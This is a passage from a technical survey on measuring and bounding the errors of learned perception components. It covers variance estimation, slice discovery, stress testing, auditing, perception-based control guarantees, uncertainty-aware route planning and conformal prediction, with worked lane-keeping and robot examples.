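*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) shows how this loss can stop a network from learning difficult regions. Dividing by $\sigma^2(x)$ weights each example by one over its learned variance. The biased lane-keeping network learned a variance of 0.0925 at corners, where the true scatter was 0.0025. If its variance on straights is 0.0025, a picture of a corner has 1/37 as much influence on the prediction as a picture of a straight. The network therefore learns slowly at corners, its errors there stay large, and the large errors keep the variance high.

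This happened on a simple sine curve with almost no noise. After ten million training updates, the network still fitted part of the curve badly and predicted high noise there. A network trained on plain squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. In a second experiment, on predicting how objects slide when pushed, the examples for which the network predicted high noise were the most important ones, because they recorded the physical interactions.

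Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}(x)$, treated as a constant during each update. With $\beta = 0.5$, the corner pictures have about six times less influence, instead of 37 times less. With $\beta = 1$, all pictures count equally. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ reduced the prediction error by two-thirds on the sliding task and by about 40% on a robot-arm task. But no value is best for every problem. If the corner errors really are random noise, it is sensible to give them less weight.

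A large network can also make the opposite mistake, because if it reproduces a training example exactly, the second term of the loss is zero and the network can reduce the first term without limit by moving the variance towards zero. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that for sufficiently flexible models the loss has no minimum unless training penalises complexity in both the prediction and the variance. With the wrong penalties, the model either fits every point and estimates almost no noise, or predicts a nearly constant value and treats everything else as noise. A small change in the penalties can switch it from one to the other.

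A simpler solution is to fit the variance afterwards, on data that the network has not seen. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, train a network only to make predictions, freeze it, and then fit a small variance model to its internal layers. They use the intermediate layers because the last one may have discarded information that affects only the variance. For example, the brightness of the road may well change how accurately a camera can measure a car's position without changing the position itself. On most of the molecular properties in one benchmark, their method described the errors better than networks that learned the prediction and the variance together.

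Jordahn and colleagues generally did not encounter the training problem that Seitzer and colleagues describe. Many of the older methods worked well after long enough training, as long as the variances were rescaled on held-out data. Without rescaling, the reported variances shrank almost to zero. Rescaling on held-out data therefore seems to matter more than the choice of loss. The rescaled variance is still only an estimate, but conformal calibration can turn it into a bound that holds with a stated probability.

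### Searching for groups with high error

Regression needs a list of variables. Slice discovery methods, which often don't need one, look for groups of inputs (slices) on which a model does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret. The search needs data from outside the training set, because a network usually fits its training data almost perfectly.

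Some methods, such as Domino and Spotlight, look for clusters of errors in a network's internal representation of the inputs. Others label the inputs with attributes and compare error rates across combinations of them. *HiBug2* (2025) gives the example of white teddy bears in a sitting pose. Both kinds of method produce a list of groups where the error may be high, sometimes with descriptions.

It is hard to know which groups these methods miss. Researchers usually test them on data with known slices and check whether the ten inputs a method ranks highest belong to the slice. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that earlier work measured precision in this way because the share of slices found depends heavily on what counts as a match. A method can get all ten inputs right and still miss hundreds of others in the slice. *HiBug2* notes that the field has no standard evaluation.

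Searching for the worst cell also tends to overstate its failure rate. Suppose a component fails 5% of the time in each of 100 cells, and an engineer runs 100 trials in each. There is a 68% probability that at least one cell will show a failure rate of 11% or more by chance. New trials in that cell would probably give a rate near 5%. The trials used to choose the worst cell therefore can't also give a fair measure of its failure rate.

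Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, observed this with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They proposed properties of test questions that might explain its errors, selected the strongest on one part of the data, and measured them again on the rest. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, questions about texts dense in names had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the others in the first part, but only 5 points lower in the second. A weakness they had deliberately built into a different test persisted: questions that needed a chain of table lookups had an error rate 67 points higher in the first half and 48 points higher in the second.

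The procedure also shuffles the properties among the questions many times to see how large a difference chance can produce. Standard permutation tests, corrected for the number of candidates, gave much the same results. Both approaches need a lot of data. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, the procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and the difference had to be at least 36 points to be confirmed about 80% of the time. Finding no confirmed difference in a small test set is therefore weak evidence that the error profile is even.

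### Searching for failures in simulation

A very reliable system may not fail at all in a random test, so slice discovery has nothing to group. Adaptive stress testing causes failures in a simulator. A learning algorithm chooses disturbances, such as errors in the perceived position of another car, and is rewarded for causing a failure with disturbances that are as likely as possible. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a well-known early use, a search for the most likely ways in which aircraft with a prototype collision-avoidance system could still collide.

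Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the algorithm adds noise to the car's perceived position. They assumed an error profile with a standard deviation along the road of 1 m plus 2% of the distance to the car, which is 2 m for a car 50 m ahead.

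| Method | Simulated runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Diffusion-based sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise sequences, uses it to generate new ones, and repeats. It found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but the collisions it found were more varied and much more probable under the assumed noise. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern, a problem known as mode collapse.

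The 94.6% is the search's success rate, not the truck's failure rate. If the assumed noise is right, the 2,000 random runs without a failure bound the truck's failure rate in this scenario at 0.15%, by the 3/n rule. In the search, errors along the road were more dangerous than sideways ones, and errors just before the collision were the most dangerous. An engineer can measure the component more carefully in the situations where its errors are most dangerous.

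The search can't find failures outside its list of disturbances. It shifted the car's perceived position but never made the car disappear, so it could not test what happens if the truck fails to detect it. The noise model also scores each time step separately, which makes a long run of errors in the same direction look extremely unlikely. A biased network produces such runs easily, so the failures the search ranks as most likely may not be the most likely on the road.

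Estimating the failure rate itself requires a different method, such as subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into more common steps. If 10% of runs bring two cars within 2 m, 10% of those bring them within 1 m, and 10% of those end in a collision, the collision rate is 0.1%. The method samples each step separately instead of relying on the whole sequence to occur by chance. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that engineers already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

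### Audits that can stop at any time

People often test AI systems informally. They try a few cases, look more closely where something went wrong, and stop when they are convinced. This is efficient, but it invalidates ordinary significance tests. Someone who checks the result after every case and can continue indefinitely will eventually see a "significant" failure even if the system has no real one.

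Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a test that allows this way of working. The auditor sets a required accuracy, such as 85%, and a minimum group size, such as 5% of all cases. The hypothesis under test is that every group of at least that size meets the requirement. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis. For each new case, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it at random, and multiplies the money by

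$$\frac{\text{probability of the result if the accuracy is 60\%}}{\text{probability of the result if the accuracy is 85\%}}.$$

The auditor guesses that a failing group has an accuracy of 60%. A wrong answer therefore multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. If the true accuracy is 85%, the average factor is 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses on average. Ville's theorem implies that if the accuracy is at least 85%, the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1/20. An auditor who reaches 20 units can therefore reject the hypothesis that the accuracy is at least 85% at the 5% level, no matter how they chose the groups or when they decided to stop. If they find a group with a true accuracy of 50%, reaching 20 units takes roughly ten cases.

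The auditor picks each group before seeing the next result, and so doesn't choose and measure a group on the same data. But the test only shows whether a failing group exists. It doesn't have to identify that group or estimate its accuracy, so it can check an error profile but not produce one.

A second bet determines whether the system passes by testing the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set number of cases and keep sampling from failing groups afterwards. The auditor can't reject this hypothesis early, because a search that has found nothing so far might still succeed. Rejecting it later shows only that this search failed. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing implies the absence of failing groups only in the limit of a large budget, and only for a strategy certain to find such a group eventually if one exists.

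Their experiments show why this condition matters. In one, they simulated a model that did poorly on the chemistry questions in a set of 448 science questions. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed the flawed model. An adaptive auditor, which used a small neural network to predict where the next errors would be, detected the flaw much more often. An auditor who knew the weak group in advance needed only 15 to 25 cases. When the model had no weak group, no method reported one.

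The other experiment was an audit of a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category of fact. Of the 28 categories, 11 fell below the required accuracy of 83%. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the category of each case, but it learned from the text to sample mostly from the weak categories.

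### Which variables to map

All the methods that start from a list of variables can miss the effect of a variable that isn't on the list, and more data cannot fix this. Suppose that a lane-keeping camera fails 20% of the time when a low sun reflects off a wet road, and never otherwise. An engineer maps its failures by curvature and speed, with five levels of each and 400 trials per cell. If a tenth of the trials in every cell take place in glare, each cell has about eight failures, or 2%. That is accurate as an average over the test conditions, but the map doesn't show that the true rate is 20% in glare and zero the rest of the time. More trials in the same mix of conditions would only measure the average more precisely.

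The map can also make failures appear to depend on the wrong variable. If the test team happened to drive the corners in the evening, glare might affect 30% of the trials at corners and 3% of those on straights. The map would then show failure rates of 6% at corners and 0.6% on straights. The engineer might collect thousands more pictures of corners in good light without making the car any safer.

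Jordahn and colleagues illustrate the same problem with artificial data in which one variable sets the average and another sets the spread. A plot against the first variable shows the same spread everywhere, although the spread varies widely with the second.

A team can look for a missing variable by checking whether the failures within a cell are evenly spread over time. In the first example, 10,000 trials produce about 200 failures. If the team ran them in 20 equal sessions and the map were complete, each session would have about ten failures. If all 200 occur in two sessions, those sessions have something in common that the map leaves out. Slice discovery can also help by grouping the failed pictures by appearance before anyone has thought of glare. It works only if the network's internal representation encodes glare, and a person still has to recognise what the pictures share.

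Each added variable multiplies the number of cells, so adding every plausible one isn't a solution. A variable is also more useful if the car can measure it while driving. The time of day and the state of the wipers are crude substitutes for glare, but they are always available to the car.

### When a profile goes out of date

A profile describes one version of a component. Retraining the component can change where it makes errors, even if the aim was to fix a single weakness. *HiBug2* reports that fixing the errors on sitting white teddy bears may also change the accuracy on groups that overlap with them. Replacing a sensor can also change the profile, because sensor noise is specific to the hardware, as Warner and colleagues point out.

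A change in the surroundings can make a profile wrong even if the component stays the same. If the car meets more corners, the error rate at corners is still correct and the engineer only needs to recalculate the average. But if a condition that the map leaves out becomes more common, the error rate in every cell changes. In the glare example, a winter in which glare affects 30% of driving instead of 10% raises the failure rate in each cell from 2% to 6%.

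The betting test can detect such a change. If the rate has risen from 2% to 6%, an engineer who bets on that rise will need about 110 new trials, on average, to reach 20 units. Each trial requires the true lane position, for example from a surveyed road. Glare affects all cells, so the engineer can pool the trials. The same rise in only one of 25 cells would bring the overall rate to just 2.16%, so detecting it quickly requires a separate test for that cell.

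## Keeping the system in states where the component is accurate

The states a system visits depend on its controller and route, and engineers can choose both. If a component is accurate only in some states, they can try to keep the system in those states. But the controller steers by the component's estimates, so one error can push the system into a state where the next error is larger, as happened to the car whose drift grew by 10% a step.

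### When errors stop growing

Dean and colleagues proved a condition under which this growth stops. The condition applies to systems with known linear dynamics, in which doubling the errors doubles the deviations they cause. The proof combines two inequalities.

The first limits the component's error. At every training state the error is at most $R_0$, and within a radius $r$ of that state it grows by at most $S$ for each unit of distance. If the system stays within a distance $D$ of the training data, and $D$ is no more than $r$, then its largest error $e$ satisfies

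$$e \le S D + R_0.$$

The second inequality limits how far the system strays. With perfect estimates, it would stay within a distance $d$ of the training data, which is the planned deviation. Errors push it further, by at most their size times a gain $G$:

$$D \le d + G e.$$

The gain $G$ is the largest deviation that any sequence of errors of at most one unit can cause, and it depends on both the controller and the dynamics. In the lane-keeping example, each steering action shifts the car by half the estimated distance and $G$ is 1, so errors of at most 0.1 m kept the car within 0.1 m of the centre. A rule that shifts the car by one and a half times the estimated distance overshoots every time and has a gain of 3.

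Substituting each inequality into the other gives

$$e \le \frac{S d + R_0}{1 - S G}, \qquad D \le \frac{d + G R_0}{1 - S G},$$

as long as $SG$ is less than 1. (The paper's statement of the theorem has $d$ where the first numerator here has $Sd$, but the steps of its proof give $Sd$. For slopes below 1 the printed bound is only looser than it needs to be. For slopes above 1 it is smaller than the proof supports.)

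The assumption about the slope holds only within the radius $r$, so the bound on $D$ must not exceed $r$. Rearranging gives the largest gain that the theorem allows:

$$G \le \frac{1 - d/r}{S + R_0/r}.$$

Suppose the error is at most 0.05 m at the training states and grows by at most 0.2 m for each metre away from them. If this bound holds up to 2 m away and the planned deviation is 0.5 m, the largest allowed gain is 0.75/0.225, or about 3.3.

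| Gain $G$ | Bound on the error | Bound on the distance from training data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 m | 0.69 m | yes |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 1.0 m | yes |
| 3 | 0.38 m | 1.6 m | yes |
| 4 | 0.75 m | 3.5 m | no, because 3.5 m is outside the radius |
| 5 | none | none | no |

These numbers come from applying the two inequalities alternately. With a gain of 2, a distance of 0.5 m allows an error of 0.15 m, which allows a distance of 0.8 m, which allows an error of 0.21 m. Each increase in distance is 40% of the one before, so the distance approaches 1.0 m. With a gain of 5, each increase is as large as the one before, so the calculated distance grows without limit.

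An error can affect only later states, so the argument is not circular, even though the system must stay near its training data for the errors to be small, and the errors must be small for it to stay there. A car that starts close enough to the training data has a small first error, so its next state is also close, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

The planned deviation $d$ is the route's distance from the training data plus the system's lag behind a moving target. If the route runs 0.3 m from the nearest training states and the car lags by up to 0.2 m, then $d$ is 0.5 m. The bound on the lag is proportional to how far the target moves in each step, so doubling the speed raises $d$ to 0.7 m and lowers the largest allowed gain from 3.3 to 2.9. A controller that reacts less to the camera has a lower gain, but it may follow the route less closely. Dean and colleagues handle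 this trade-off by adding the condition to the optimisation problem that produces the controller.

They also assume that the state determines the picture, so the state has to include lighting and anything else that changes what the camera records.

### Is the condition too strict?

Worst-case conditions often rule out controllers that would be safe, but Dean and colleagues show that this one is no stricter than necessary for systems in which a constant error does as much damage as any other sequence of errors of the same size. If the gain of such a system is $1/S$ or more, some error function with slope $S$ prevents it from settling at its target.

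The lane-keeping car belongs to this class. Its gain is 1, so the condition requires a slope below 1. The network with $v = -1.2\,d$, where $d$ is the car's distance from the lane centre, had a slope of 1.2, and its car left the road. With $v = -0.8\,d$, the steering rule gives $d(k+1) = 0.9\,d(k)$, and the car returns to the centre.

The direction of the error matters too. A network with $v = +1.2\,d$ also has a slope of 1.2, but it estimates the distance at more than double its true value. The steering rule then gives $d(k+1) = -0.1\,d(k)$, so the car is back near the centre almost at once. An engineer who knows only the slope has to allow for error in the harmful direction, but one who has also measured the direction could prove that this second network is safe.

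### Measuring the slope

The bound is only as good as the value of $S$. To estimate it, Dean and colleagues sample many states around each training state, divide the change in error by the distance for each one, and take the largest result. This can miss the steepest direction, so they add a margin:

$$S \le \hat{S}\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}\right) + \frac{L\,\varepsilon}{\tau}.$$

Here $\hat{S}$ is the largest slope in the samples, and $\varepsilon$ is the greatest distance from any point in the neighbourhood to its nearest sample. $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the error can change between any two nearby points, and the steepest slope occurs farther than $\tau$ from the training state. With $\hat{S} = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ m, $\tau = 0.5$ m and $L = 0.3$, the slope is at most 0.25, and the largest allowed gain falls from 3.3 to 2.7. The samples don't provide $L$ or $\tau$,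 so the engineer has to justify both in some other way.

Sampling a neighbourhood of radius $r$ on a grid takes about $(r/\varepsilon)^n$ points, where $\varepsilon$ is the grid spacing and $n$ is the number of state variables. For a radius of 2 m and a spacing of 0.05 m, that is 40 points for one variable, 1,600 for two, 64,000 for three and about four billion for six. Each training state needs its own set of points. The number of pixels in the picture doesn't affect the count, so the method is practical for a camera on a vehicle with two or three relevant variables. A robot arm with many joints has too many variables for the method to be practical.

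### Tests in simulation

Dean and colleagues tested the theorem with three components. The first was a linear model that located a blurry white circle in 64-by-64-pixel pictures. The other two used dashboard pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator. One was a visual odometry system that matched each new picture to a database of about 200 pictures with known positions. The other was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 pictures. For all three, the error rose with distance from the training data roughly as the theory assumes.

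For each component, Dean and colleagues used 200 runs to compare robust controllers, which satisfied the condition, with standard controllers, which ignored it. The standard controllers drove the system away from its training data until the estimates failed and the system lost its route. The robust controllers kept the system close to the training data, even with visual odometry, whose error can jump suddenly when the matching fails. Such a jump violates the assumption about the slope, but Dean and colleagues suggest that the robust controller avoided the states where the matching would have failed.

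These tests are better evidence for the mechanism than for the guarantee. The results are medians and quartiles, which show little about the worst of the 200 runs. The "car" was also a point mass that could accelerate independently in two directions, which is much easier to control than a car with a steering wheel.

Another way to keep the system near its training data is to collect data everywhere it might go. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, study a certainty-equivalent controller, which treats every estimate as exact. They first show why a small average error is not enough for this controller, using an unstable system whose component is perfect throughout an interval except at a single point, where it outputs zero. The average error over the interval is zero, but a route through that point leaves the controller without the correction it needs,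 and the system reaches the edge of the interval. Beyond the edge the component outputs zero everywhere, so the controller does nothing and the system diverges.

The remedy is to sample the region evenly. During data collection the system has a second sensor, which is simple and noisy but works everywhere. The procedure is as follows:

1. Reset the system and choose a target at random in the region.
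2. Drive to the target using the second sensor.
3. Record a picture there, along with the second sensor's reading.
4. After many repetitions, estimate the position in a new picture as a weighted average of the readings recorded with similar pictures.

With high probability, the error of this estimator is then below a single bound everywhere in the region. For the guarantee to hold, the region must extend beyond the planned route by at least the gain times the error bound. For example, if the gain is 2, the error bound is 0.5 m, and the route stays within 10 m of the origin, the region must extend at least 11 m from the origin.

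Dean and Recht prove that the performance lost by using the estimates instead of the true positions shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(p+4)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $T$ is the number of samples and $p$ is the number of state variables that affect the picture. Halving this loss therefore takes about $2^{p+4}$ times as much data, or 64 times as much if two variables affect the picture and 1,024 times if six do.

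A simulated drone with a downward-facing camera was trained on circles with radii of 35 to 45 m. It could then follow an oval that came within 38 m of the centre. On an oval that came within 32 m, it entered the unsampled area, its errors grew, and it never recovered, even though its estimates were briefly accurate again. A simulated car failed on a route entirely within its sampled positions. The view from a dashboard also depends on the car's heading, and the training data did not cover headings densely. With a mapping system that kept adding new pictures to its database, the car drove the same route without trouble.

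### Choosing a route

Distance from the training data is only a proxy for error. A robot with a map of where its sensors work well can use that map to choose its route. Before satellite navigation, ships did something similar by staying near the coast, where sailors could tell where they were. *Coastal Navigation* (Roy, Burgard and colleagues, 1999) applied the idea to a robot that works out its position from walls and other features. In the middle of a large hall, few features are in range and crowds block the sensors, so the planner took into account how informative each place was and how many people were likely to be there. The museum guide robot Minerva used this planner for two weeks at the Smithsonian National Museum of American History.

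An ordinary route planner can't account for how well a robot knows its position, because it treats two robots at the same place as being in the same state, even if one of them is lost. *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots* (Roy and Thrun, 1999) adds the robot's uncertainty about its position as an extra state variable, so the planner can look for a route that reaches the goal with low uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, this helped most when the robot's ability to locate itself was poor.

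*Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations*, by Platt, Tedrake and colleagues, extends this to continuous movement. A belief is a probability distribution over the system's possible states, here a bell curve with a mean and a variance. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present belief to one centred on the goal with a small variance. This is hard because future beliefs depend on measurements the robot has not yet taken.

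Their solution uses a property of the Kalman filter. For a single quantity, if the variance before a measurement is $\Gamma$ and the sensor's noise variance at that place is $W$, then the variance afterwards is

$$\frac{\Gamma\,W}{\Gamma + W}.$$

This formula does not include the measured value, so the planner can calculate in advance how much a measurement at a given place will reduce the variance. If the variance of the robot's position is 1 m², a measurement in the dark, with a noise variance of 4 m², reduces it to 0.8 m². Under a lamp, where the noise variance is 0.01 m², a measurement reduces it to about 0.01 m², a typical error of 10 cm, so a short trip to the lamp may well be worthwhile.

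The mean does depend on the measurement, so the planner assumes that each future measurement will be the most likely one. The robot makes a new plan when its estimate departs too far from the current plan. Platt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the robot needs only a finite number of new plans to reach its goal, because each large departure comes with a reduction in variance, which makes the next large departure harder.

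The proof requires that the robot's movements have no random part and that the measurement errors average to zero. A biased learned component breaks the second requirement, and each new picture lowers the calculated variance but not the bias. If the bias is larger in the dark, the planner will rate dark routes too highly.

These planners also need a map of the errors before they start. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner for robots in buildings they have not seen before. It represents the building as a network of places joined by paths, each with a travel time and a probability of failure, and looks for the route with the lowest expected time. For example, one route might take 60 seconds but have a 10% chance of a failure that adds 300 seconds, while another takes 75 seconds and never fails. The expected times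 are 90 and 75 seconds, so the planner chooses the second route.

The failure probabilities come from two networks. The first learns which patches of a picture will cause errors in the robot's distance estimates, using true distances from a depth camera. These errors are common, so training data is plentiful. The second network predicts failures, such as collisions, from those patches alone. Failures are rare, and a network trained to predict them from whole pictures would learn the peculiarities of the training building. Rabiee and colleagues trained such a network for comparison, and it did about as well as the two-network method in the familiar environment but much worse in a new one.

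As the robot drives, it uses each prediction to update its estimate of the path's failure probability. If the initial estimate is 10% and the prediction from one picture alone is 50%, the estimate rises to 50%. A second such picture raises it to 90%. This calculation treats successive pictures as independent evidence, which they rarely are, so the robot may become too sure that a path is dangerous or that it is safe.

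The comparison was with a planner that learned only from its own past failures on each path:

| Setting | Tasks | Completed, predicting failures | Completed, learning from past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot, whole floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulation | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The real-robot tests are small. On the building floor, one planner had all four failures, which would happen by chance about 11% of the time if the two planners were equally good. The simulation is stronger evidence. In it, the system avoided failures while taking almost no longer than a planner that knew the true failure probabilities. It recognised only a little over 70% of failures of each kind, and most of its mistakes involved obstacles that looked unlike those in the training data. The system reduces failures but gives no bound on how many remain.

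### Planning with a state-dependent bound

The method of *VISION-SLS*, from April 2026, combines route choice with a worst-case guarantee. It works in three steps:

1. A pretrained vision network and a smaller trained network reduce each picture to a few numbers, three in the case of the car. Training makes these numbers match a linear function of the state as closely as possible and rewards sets of numbers from which the state can be worked out over several time steps.
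2. On separate data, an optimiser fits a polynomial that lies above the remaining errors as a function of the state. This is the error profile.
3. A second optimiser chooses the planned path and the controller together. For each candidate, it calculates a tube around the path that contains every state the system could reach if the errors stay within the profile, and it requires the whole tube to lie in the safe set.

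The third step is the main difference from the theorem of Dean and colleagues, in which the error depends on the distance from the training data. Here the width of the tube depends on the error bounds along the path, so changing the path changes the width. The optimisation also penalises wide tubes, so the optimiser selects paths through states where the component is accurate, without a separate instruction to gather information.

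In one test, a simulated car had to reach a parking space using an overhead camera whose image had an almost opaque patch in the middle. The planned path went around the patch. A certainty-equivalent planner, which chose its path as if the state were known exactly and calculated the tube afterwards, planned a path through it. A third planner favored states where the component was accurate but left no safety margin for errors. The table gives the share of 750 simulated runs per task (50 from each of 15 starting states) that reached the goal without a collision.

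| Task | Error bound | VISION-SLS | Certainty-equivalent planner | Planner without margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-dark problem | varies with the state | 100% | 90% | 88% |
| Car with overhead camera | varies with the state | 98.5% | 93.5% | 48% |
| Quadrotor with onboard camera | varies with the state | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| Humanoid robot, no camera | constant | 100% | 100% | 2% |

Choosing informative states improved the success rate in the first two tasks. In the quadrotor task it narrowed the tube but did not prevent any failures, because the certainty-equivalent planner had none. The last column shows that a planner still needs a safety margin when it visits states where the component is accurate.

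In the humanoid task, the robot had to do a backflip using measurements of its joints and body position, with a constant error bound of 0.001. A constant bound doesn't favour any state over another, and the certainty-equivalent planner found the same solution. In the only test on a real robot, which also used a constant bound (0.05), a small wheeled robot crossed an office three times using its camera and stayed inside its tube each time. This is evidence that the controller can run on real hardware, but it didn't test whether the robot would choose a route with better visibility. Three runs without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, by the exact formula behind the 3/n rule.

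The car broke its constraints in 1.6% of runs despite the worst-case guarantee, which depends on assumptions that the experiment did not fully meet. The fitted error bound held at 91.4% of 500 test states when the engineers used 50 calibration points, and at 99% when they used 500 or more. If each step had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the bound, 26% of 30-step runs would exceed it at least once. Most of these errors would do no harm, because a single large error rarely pushes the car out of its tube.

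The experiments also left out a term that the proof requires. The method uses a straight-line approximation of the car's curved motion around the planned path, and the tube should be wide enough to include the approximation error. The appendix justifies omitting the term by reporting that the constraints held in 100% of cases without it, which does not fit the 1.6% for the car. Either omission could explain the violations.

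### Goals where the component is poor

All of these methods work best when the system can avoid the difficult states, but sometimes it can't because the goal is in one of them.

Under Dean and colleagues' theorem, the guarantee weakens quickly as the goal moves away from the training states. In the earlier example, the planned deviation was 0.5 m and the largest allowed gain was 3.3. If the goal is 1.5 m from the nearest training state, the largest allowed gain falls to 1.1, and a gain of 1 guarantees only that the system stays within 0.44 m of its planned path. If the goal is 2 m away, at the edge of the radius, no controller that responds to the estimates meets the condition.

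A planner that avoids every state where the AI component is inaccurate may never reach its goal. In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), a vehicle rejects every path that crosses a region where its perception model is unreliable. If no path remains, it backs up slightly and turns away. This is sensible if there is another route, but if the goal is in such a region, the vehicle will keep turning away unless its assessment of the region changes.

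The light-dark problem, which VISION-SLS takes from Platt and colleagues, has a goal of this kind. A robot starts in a dim area and has to stop in another part of it, with the light off to one side. In the VISION-SLS version, the error bound is $0.02\,(p_x - 2)^2$, where $p_x$ is the robot's horizontal position. The bound is zero in the light at $p_x = 2$ and 0.08 at the goal, where $p_x = 0$. The robot has to stop within 0.15 of the goal, and it succeeded in every run by moving towards the light first. But the error bound at the goal was only about half the tolerance. If the goal were at $p_x = -1.5$, the bound there would be 0.245, which exceeds the tolerance, and the robot would have to rely on measurements it took earlier in the light.

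How far it can do so depends on how quickly that information goes out of date. Suppose that a vehicle has to park within 0.3 m of a mark in a dark bay. Its camera is accurate to 0.05 m in the light and 0.5 m in the dark. In the dark it can ignore the camera and count the turns of its wheels, which adds up to 0.04 m of error per metre driven. After $n$ metres, its error is at most

$$0.05 + 0.04\,n.$$

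The error bound stays below the 0.3 m limit for about the first 6 m of darkness. If the direct route crosses 10 m of darkness, the error can reach 0.45 m. A longer route with only 5 m of darkness at the end keeps the error to 0.25 m, which is within the limit. If the mark is 8 m from the nearest light, the error can reach 0.37 m, and no route can guarantee that it stays below 0.3 m.

Along with a different route, the vehicle needs a controller that gives the camera less weight in the dark, just as the filter with a known noise level did in rain. If the vehicle enters the dark with an error of 0.05 m and keeps steering by half the distance its camera estimates, it can be 0.28 m off after one step and 0.39 m off after two, and the detour is wasted.

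If no route is good enough, the remedy depends on why the component is inaccurate at the goal. If the training data contained no pictures of the bay, the engineer can collect some. In the example from the theorem, adding training states at the goal reduces the planned deviation from 1.5 m to zero, and the error bound for a gain of 1 falls from 0.44 m to 0.06 m. This assumes the component is as accurate at the new training states as at the old ones. If the bay is too dark for the camera, the error there will still be 0.5 m after training, and the bound becomes 0.63 m. More pictures won't help in that case, but a headlamp or a reflective marker might. Otherwise the vehicle has to stop in the light and hand over control to a person or another system.

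## Error bounds for each region of states that hold with a stated probability

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to compute a bound that will contain the next error with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It works for any component and any shape of error distribution.

### A bound from ranks

Suppose an engineer has measured the lane-keeping camera's error on 19 pictures, and the largest error was 0.42 m. If a new picture comes from the same mix of conditions, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 20 errors, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. The new error is therefore at most 0.42 m with at least 95% probability.

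With more pictures, the engineer can ignore a few of the largest errors. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of failure and there are $n$ recorded errors, the bound is the error with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 99 errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest. With only 18 errors, the formula gives rank 19, which doesn't exist, so the bound is infinite.

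In the usual form of conformal prediction, split conformal prediction, the engineer splits the data, trains the component on one part and ranks its errors on the other, the calibration set. Errors on the training data are unusually small and would make the bound too low.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 20 errors is equally likely. Independent pictures from one distribution are exchangeable, but 19 summer pictures and a winter one are not. The same is true of 19 successive frames from one drive and a frame from another, because the 19 resemble each other more than they resemble the new one.

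The 95% is also an average over calibration sets. An engineer who happens to draw 19 easy pictures gets a low bound and goes on using it. In nearly one case in twenty, the largest of 19 errors is a bound that fewer than 85% of new errors stay within. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how this risk shrinks with more data. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the true failure rate is at most

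$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 calibration errors, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 8.9%. A more exact calculation in the same paper gives about 6.2%.

### What the average hides

Interval coverage is how often a stated error range contains the true value. Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over states. Suppose that 90% of pictures show straights, where the error is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 m, and 10% show corners, where it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.6 m. With a large calibration set, the 95% bound is 0.3 m. Every error on a straight is below 0.3 m, but only half of the errors at corners are. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, as promised, but a car that takes a corner on every drive would have an error above the bound in at least half of its drives.

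*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and these ranges are right for 95% of patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Conditional coverage would require the ranges to be right 95% of the time within every group of patients with exactly the same age, history and symptoms.

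### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every state

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2012, *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*) proved that no method can guarantee conditional coverage in any useful form without assumptions about the distribution. The proof compares two distributions that are too similar to tell apart using the data.

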